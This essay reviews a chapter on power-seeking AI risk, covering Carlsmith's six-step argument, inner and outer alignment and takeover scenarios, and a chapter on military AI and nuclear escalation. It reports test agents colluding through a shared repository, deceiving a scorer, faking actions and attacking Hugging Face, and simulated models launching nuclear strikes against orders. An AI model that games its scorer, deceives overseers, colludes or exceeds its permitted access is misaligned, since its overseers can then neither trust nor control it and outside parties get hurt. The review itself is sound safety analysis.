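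The chapter's estimate of the danger comes from an argument with exactly six steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers the chance that all of the following happen by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands what power would let it do, and outperforms the best people at tasks such as research or persuasion.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it.
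3. It is much harder to build such systems without a tendency to seek power than to build ones that have the tendency but look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing, say, over a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain at about 5% and called the number "highly-unstable". Burden and colleagues report the 5% figure, but Carlsmith had raised it to more than 10% in May 2022, over a year before the book came out.

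This argument is better than the one it replaces because it doesn't rely on a sudden jump or on AI that maximises a utility function. Its third step is also about what developers will find difficult and what they will be tempted to release, which is the kind of claim needed to answer Garfinkel's objection.

### Outer and inner alignment

Burden and colleagues divide the technical problem in two. The *outer* alignment problem is that developers don't know how to reward exactly the behaviour they want. They might train an assistant by rating its answers and reinforcing the highly rated ones. But a rating is only a proxy for helpfulness. Helping people may be the best way for a weak system to raise its ratings, whereas a much more capable system could fool the raters or take control of the rating process. A system rewarded for a company's profits might likewise learn to hide losses from auditors.

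The *inner* alignment problem would remain even if the reward were perfect. Training selects a system for its behaviour, and developers can't easily see the reasons for that behaviour. The system might be doing the task as intended, or it might have acquired some other goal in training and be behaving well until it can pursue that goal safely. Burden and colleagues say that far more possible systems would be pretending in this way than doing the task as intended. Garfinkel's point about aeroplane windows applies here too, because the number of possible systems of each kind doesn't determine which kind training will produce. Burden and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how serious the inner problem will be in practice.

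Either kind of failure could come with rapid or gradual progress, which gives four scenarios:

| | Outer failure: AI pursues a badly chosen objective | Inner failure: AI pursues some other goal it acquired in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | One system rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes over in order to, say, maximise production. | One system takes over in the same way, for an arbitrary goal or simply to gain resources. |
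| **Gradual progress** | Many systems run companies and police forces. They reduce *reported* crime and raise wealth *on paper*, and people slowly lose control. | Many systems behave obediently until they are strong enough not to. They take over during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. |

If AI progress is fast, the type of failure makes little difference, because either system could dominate the world. If progress is gradual, the point of no return would probably come sooner with an inner failure than with an outer one. Systems with an inner failure only have to stop people from taking back control, which is easier than keeping the official figures looking good, as systems with an outer failure must do. The point of no return would come sooner still if the systems were good at cooperating.

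The gradual outer failure is the hardest to classify. Humans may not go extinct, and Burden and colleagues compare the result to today's world, with machines in place of powerful companies and states. Whether that is an existential catastrophe depends on what one thinks humanity's potential is.

### How AI systems have behaved since

When Burden and colleagues wrote their chapter, language models such as GPT-3 could write essays and answer questions but reasoned inconsistently. They call these models "generally not that useful for assisting with practical tasks" and "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, meaning that the models only continue a text by following patterns in their training data.

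The remark about usefulness is badly out of date. In 2025, a METR trial found that AI slowed software developers down, although Cotra told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that she didn't expect this to last. By February 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence, the model Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once in six attempts. Each task would take a person more than eight hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that, by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at certain programming jobs that take a person years or even decades, where the results are easy to check and few new ideas are needed.

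The term "stochastic parrot" is now a poor guide to how models behave. The chapter's discussion of outer alignment describes recent models much better, although it was written about hypothetical systems. "Stochastic parrot" is also partly a claim that models have no intentions, which test scores can't settle.

In 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release and had another AI review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review detected many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, which would have been a more worrying kind of deception.

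In a far more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting a particular software flaw. OpenAI had mistakenly given some of the agents impossible tasks. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had turned a shared software repository into a message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

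Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify answers found by cheating, so they set up projects to deceive it. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained faked actions, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the fakery they saw was small in scale, and the agents' recorded reasoning about it concerned the scorer, not human investigators.

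This is strong evidence for the first half of the chapter's worry, that capable systems will tamper with whatever produces their scores. The second half, that they will eventually make sure humans can never interfere, goes well beyond anything these agents did. The agents were also taking a test, whereas the chapter is about training, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate earlier incidents from training. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release.

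The case also bears on the chapter's replies to critics such as Garfinkel, who hoped that developers would notice bad behaviour in weaker systems and correct it. METR had noticed cheating in 2025, but a year later OpenAI's agents were cheating in teams. Garfinkel also thought that an intelligent system would tend to understand what people want from it. The agents understood well enough to recognise that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in anyway.

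Drexler's proposal looks less safe too. Each agent had one bounded task in its own sealed environment, but they found each other and pooled their work. They were general-purpose models with narrow jobs, so this isn't a full test of what Drexler had in mind. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. That is hard to explain if each agent was simply maximising its own score, as the chapter's account of outer failure would suggest. The agents' behaviour does make the chapter's brief warning about cooperation look more important.

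### The forecasts

Burden and colleagues also discuss when powerful AI might arrive. One source of evidence is scaling laws, which relate a language model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Multiplying these by $x$ divides the error by $x$ raised to some power between 0 and 1. If that power were 0.05, ten times the computing power would cut the error by about 11%. Some of these trends span more than seven orders of magnitude, so they are a reasonable guide to future error, but they don't show which abilities models will gain as the error falls.

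Their dates come from "biological anchors", a method Cotra published in 2020. It estimates the cost of training a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks humans do, and when that will be cheap enough for someone to try. It gave transformative AI, meaning AI defined by its impact on the world, a chance of over 10% by 2036, 50% by 2055 and 80% by 2100.

This depends heavily on how fast spending on computation grows, and the chapter is inconsistent about that. Burden and colleagues write that the computing power behind leading AI systems has doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, but the caption to their graph gives a doubling time of 5.7 months until about 2015 and 9.9 months after that. Computing power would grow more than elevenfold a year at the first rate and a little over twofold at the last.

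Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, before the book appeared, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. The 2050 figure was slightly earlier than the method's 2055. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on the method, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that most of the method's disputed assumptions held up but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

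In February 2026 Cotra told 80,000 Hours that in the early 2030s AI would probably beat the best human experts at any job they can do remotely from a computer. That milestone differs from transformative AI, so the dates aren't strictly comparable, but the change is large. Burden and colleagues thought there were "only decades" to prepare, whereas on Cotra's newer view there was about one decade when the book came out.

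Even Cotra's recent forecasts have been too slow. In January 2026, she expected that by December the best model would complete half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March she had raised her guess to over 100 hours. She also gave a 0.5% chance that, before the end of 2026, some group of AI systems would escape human control so thoroughly that even the US military couldn't stop it. Carlsmith's revised 10%, spread evenly from 2022 to 2070, comes to about 0.2% a year. The two estimates are for different outcomes, and nobody expects the risk to be spread evenly, but 0.5% is a lot for a year in which Cotra thought that "nothing too crazy" would most likely happen.

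### How far the chapter moves beyond Bostrom

In the afterword, Beard presents the chapter as part of the field's turn towards complex systems. Beard reads it as recording a shift in focus from what very advanced AI could do in theory to the difficulty of aligning AI with human society, and as arguing that AI risk must be understood through the relations between AI and human systems.

Burden and colleagues welcome the arrival of social scientists, and they prefer "transformative AI" to "superintelligence" because it emphasizes effects. They mention dangers other than misalignment, including deliberate misuse, nuclear instability and a decline in people's ability to reason together about hard problems. Their gradual scenarios also depend on human institutions, since competition drives deployment and a war or natural disaster can provide the opening for a takeover.

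But the other dangers get one paragraph, and the four research programmes that the chapter describes are all technical:

- *Iterated amplification* breaks a hard task into parts that a person can check, trains AI on each part, and then trains another system to imitate the combined result.
- *Debate* has two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- *Interpretability* tries to work out what is happening inside a neural network.
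- *Embedded agency* looks for a mathematical account of how an AI relates to the world that contains it.

The chapter's framing is also closer to Bostrom's than Beard's description suggests. Burden and colleagues define their subject as preventing risks at least comparable to human extinction in moral significance. Their one estimate of catastrophe comes from Carlsmith, who defines catastrophe as Ord does. They end by appealing to "the many future generations who could come after us", a longtermist reason to care. The chapter reconstructs Bostrom's argument, answers its critics and updates its scenarios, so it is best described as a revision of his approach with some added interest in human systems.

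The July 2026 attack suggests that the addition deserved more space. The agents were the hazard, but they could talk to each other only because OpenAI had given them a shared repository, and they got into Hugging Face partly by using working credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet. Better alignment might have kept the agents from trying, but ordinary security might also have prevented many of them from succeeding, whatever their goals were.

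## Military AI and nuclear weapons

*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023), the book's tenth chapter, examines how the AI that armed forces have now or will have soon could contribute to a global catastrophe, leaving aside misaligned superintelligence. Maas and his colleagues conclude that swarms of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator, are unlikely to cause such a catastrophe in the near future. They think the effect of AI on nuclear weapons is much more dangerous.

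The first conclusion depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Many of the dangers in the book would kill hundreds of millions of people, so the exact threshold matters little for them. It matters more for a drone attack, which might kill hundreds of thousands or a few million. Maas and colleagues therefore set the threshold at one million or more deaths, within minutes to several years, across several regions of the world. A weapon that can't reach this threshold can't reach the higher ones that other researchers use either. The condition about regions matters as much as the number, because a war that killed a million people in one country wouldn't count.

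### Could drone swarms kill a million people?

A 2017 survey counted 49 deployed autonomous weapon systems that could attack targets without an operator, and a UN report in 2021 suggested that a Turkish-made drone had autonomously attacked soldiers fleeing a battle in Libya. Maas and colleagues doubt that terrorists could use such weapons on a global scale, because a group would have to acquire an enormous fleet without anyone noticing. A group might do more harm by attacking infrastructure that a whole region depends on, but it wouldn't need autonomous weapons for that.

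A state could afford far more drones. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against these weapons, assumes that a small drone costs $100 and that half of them fail. Each death then takes two drones. Doubling the cost to pay for delivery gives, for 100,000 deaths,

$$100{,}000 \times 2 \times 100 \times 2 = 40 \text{ million dollars}.$$

The arithmetic is right, and for one million deaths it gives two million drones for $400 million, or $200 each. The assumptions look too generous. In 2025 Ukraine had contracts for 1.52 million drones and set aside over 44 billion hryvnias for first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine's MoD sends 420,000 UAVs to the frontline*. If the two figures cover the same orders, each drone cost about $700. An earlier purchase of 1.6 million drones of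 various types cost about $2.73 billion according to Aviacionline, or about $1,700 each.

The success rate may also be too high. UNN's *RF plans to produce over 7.3 million strike drones in 2026* reports that Ukrainian forces struck over 160,000 targets in April 2026. Ukraine planned to make seven million drones that year, or about 580,000 a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. Even if drones made all of those strikes, they hit one target for every three or four drones built. The comparison is very loose, because some drones only carry cameras and hitting a target doesn't always kill anyone.

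If each drone costs $700 and Aguirre's other assumptions hold, killing a million people would cost $2.8 billion. A US Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs $48.5 million, so the same money would buy nearly 60 of them. Maas and colleagues thought swarms were less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. Ukrainian prices strengthen their case, at least for states that already have nuclear weapons. A state without nuclear weapons might still find drones easier to get, because drones don't require fissile material.

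Their argument about production has held up much worse. They cite a 2019 forecast by Janes, a defence information company, that the world would buy 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. Ukraine's forces were due to receive three million FPV drones in 2025 alone, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Armed Forces of Ukraine will receive 3 million FPV drones*. That is 1,500 times the ten-year forecast for the whole world.

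Drone output has kept growing. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian president was aiming for 20 million. In October, the defence ministry said that deliveries so far in 2026 were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025 (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). Ukrainian intelligence said that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026 (Romanenko, 2026, *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*). RBC-Ukraine (2026) puts the increase over 2025 at three million, which implies that Russia made about four million in 2025. Ukraine has reasons to exaggerate its own output and Russia's plans, but even a tenth of these numbers would be far above the forecast.

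Janes was probably counting large military aircraft, not cheap disposable ones, so its forecast was a poor guide to how many small drones states could build. Maas and colleagues did warn that states preparing to fight an equal opponent might increase production quickly, and this has now happened. At the rate Ukraine claims to produce drones, it would take about ten weeks to make the two million in Aguirre's scenario.

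These figures don't cover autonomous weapons, since a person normally flies an FPV drone, although Powers mentions a British deal to use Ukrainian battlefield data for developing AI drone swarms. An attacker would also have to get millions of short-range drones to several parts of the world and past improving defences, and a state that tried it would risk nuclear retaliation. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine attributes 60% of Russian army losses to FPV drones, so they can clearly do enormous harm, but those losses occurred over years and mostly in one war zone.

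*Could Slaughterbots Wipe Out Humanity?* (Turchin, 2018) lists conditions for drones to become a global catastrophic risk, including a price below $1 each. This price condition makes more sense for a threat to all of humanity than for a threshold of one million deaths. On Aguirre's assumptions, killing 10% of humanity would take 1.6 billion drones, or 160 years of Ukraine's claimed output. So production is still a serious limit under the higher thresholds, but no longer under the one that Maas and colleagues chose.

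Maas and colleagues' overall conclusion about swarms is probably still right, because delivery, defences and the fear of retaliation are obstacles to an attack. These obstacles are much smaller for a government attacking its own population. The chapter mentions repression and genocide as cases that need more research, but a government could kill a million people inside its own borders without the deaths meeting the chapter's definition of a global catastrophe.

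### How AI could lead to nuclear war

Nuclear weapons are different because nobody doubts that they could kill a million people. The US war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million. Some climate scientists think that 100 bombs dropped on cities could cool the climate enough to put two billion people at risk of starvation, though others dispute the models. AI adds to this danger if it makes nuclear war more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a war on the scale of the 1962 plan had a 1% chance each year, and AI raised this to 1.1%. The expected number of deaths would rise by 285,000 a year.

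Maas and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a conflict could become nuclear:

- *Intentional escalation*: a state knowingly escalates because it expects to gain, for instance by destroying its rival's weapons first.
- *Inadvertent escalation*: a state uses nuclear weapons because of incorrect information.
- *Catalytic escalation*: a third party provokes a nuclear war between two others.
- *Accidental escalation*: human and machine failures lead to nuclear use without a deliberate, properly informed decision.

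They then describe six ways AI could contribute. Most concern nuclear command and control, meaning the people and the warning, communication and weapon systems involved in ordering, carrying out or preventing nuclear strikes.

The most direct route is to let AI order a nuclear launch or choose targets without supervision. The Soviet Union came close with Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once officials switched it on in a crisis, it would launch the arsenal semi-automatically, with a few human operators still involved, if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. A fully automatic version could turn a false alarm into an accidental war. Maas and colleagues found few states interested in building one.

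Experiments with language models support that caution. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues had five models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders. These were role-playing exercises with models that are now out of date, so they are weak evidence of what current systems would do.

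People may also keep control of the decision but have too little time to make it well, because AI speeds up fighting. Leaders may misjudge what the other side's AI can do, so a system can add to the danger before anyone deploys it. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, adds that commanders might follow an AI recommendation instead of waiting for a detailed analysis. Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think, but not if their opponents are speeding up too.

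The third route is through the systems around nuclear command, such as power grids, intelligence databases and the vehicles that carry warheads. Fujimoto and Benz describe Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a US plan to connect information from all the armed forces and use AI to analyse it. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command. AI could influence what the people with the authority to launch weapons see and believe, even though the plan doesn't give AI that authority.

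The fourth is a corrupted information environment. AI makes convincing disinformation easier to produce, and a third party could use it to make two nuclear states distrust each other, which could lead to catalytic escalation.

Cyberattacks, the fifth route, could have a similar effect. AI may help attackers get into nuclear command systems, and the victim may not know who attacked or why. Some countries use the same equipment for conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant only to disrupt conventional forces could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. AI also helps defenders, and Maas and colleagues don't claim to know which side will gain more.

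The sixth route is the effect of military AI on strategic stability, meaning how safe each side feels from a first strike. From the chapter's examples, it is possible to follow this one all the way to a launch:

1. One state sends autonomous naval drones to follow its rival's nuclear-armed submarines. It may only want to keep watch.
2. The rival relies on those submarines to survive a surprise attack and strike back. It can't tell whether the drones are there to observe them or to help destroy them.
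3. Because it is less sure that it could retaliate, it prepares to launch its land-based missiles at the first warning of an attack.
4. In a crisis, its warning system reports incoming missiles. The report is false, but the leaders have only minutes and fear losing their weapons if they wait.
5. They order a launch.

This is inadvertent escalation, and people make every decision. If the drones had made the first state confident that it could destroy all the submarines, and it had attacked, the escalation would have been intentional. The sequence could also stop at any point. The drones might lose the submarines, or an officer might doubt the warning, as Stanislav Petrov did in the Soviet Union in 1983. Maas and colleagues don't estimate the probability of any of the routes.

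In this example, the drones are new, but false alarms, short warning times and the fear of a first strike are decades old. The chapter thus applies the book's idea that a hazard is most dangerous where it meets an existing vulnerability. Maas and colleagues list several such vulnerabilities, including forces ready to launch quickly, ageing command systems and a lack of dialogue between rivals.

The same technology can threaten two countries very differently. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and its nuclear command systems don't support conventional operations. China has weapons on land and at sea that can be used for either nuclear or conventional missions. Better submarine tracking would probably be a bigger problem for Britain than for China, while China would be more likely than Britain to mistake an attack on its conventional forces for an attack on its nuclear ones.

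The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) similarly defines risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, and adds that AI may raise all three at once. If AI raised each by a quarter, the risk would nearly double.

### What states have promised

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) see a shared preference among nuclear-armed states for keeping AI out of launch authority. This is good news about the first route, but the other five don't require AI to have launch authority, so a state could keep a promise to withhold it and still become more likely to start a nuclear war.

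It would also be hard to check whether a state was keeping an agreement on military AI. Under an earlier arms control treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no comparable test that experts would all accept, and want AI researchers to help develop one. Until then, governments could still share information about their military AI and how they test it, which might at least correct some of their worst assumptions about each other.

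Meanwhile, older limits on nuclear weapons have weakened. New START, the treaty that capped US and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026, after Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Maas and colleagues had called the future of arms control uncertain, and by their reasoning the loss of limits and dialogue makes all six routes more dangerous.

Diplomacy on military AI in general had produced little binding law by the time Garcia wrote. A UN expert group on autonomous weapons had been meeting since 2017 without agreeing on a treaty, partly because it works by consensus. Large majorities of states supported UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and on military AI in 2024. More than 50 states also endorsed a voluntary declaration on responsible military use of AI, which has no penalties.

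### Military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar argue that both AI safety researchers and military ethicists have overlooked AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations by themselves. Safety researchers tend to worry about a future superintelligence, and ethicists about armed robots. A robot that escapes control eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, but software needs neither and can copy itself.

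They think states have strong reasons to build such agents. A state can coerce an opponent by threatening its electricity, fuel and water. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate even if an attack destroyed its government. Competition could push states to deploy agents before testing them properly.

The criticism of Maas and colleagues is partly fair. They discuss AI cyberattacks, but mostly as a way to start a nuclear war, and don't consider what happens if a state loses control of its own cyber agent. Dubber and Lazar, however, define catastrophe more loosely. They put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of their scale, which killed about 230,000 people, less than a quarter of the number Maas and colleagues require. Dubber and Lazar also knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military cyber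 agent. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes loss of control easier to imagine, although the agents were not military systems and did not shut down anyone's power or water.

Dubber and Lazar want governments to keep these agents away from rogue actors and to develop defences against them. They also recommend making infrastructure more resilient, with backups that work without computers. These backups would also help after an ordinary cyberattack or equipment failure.
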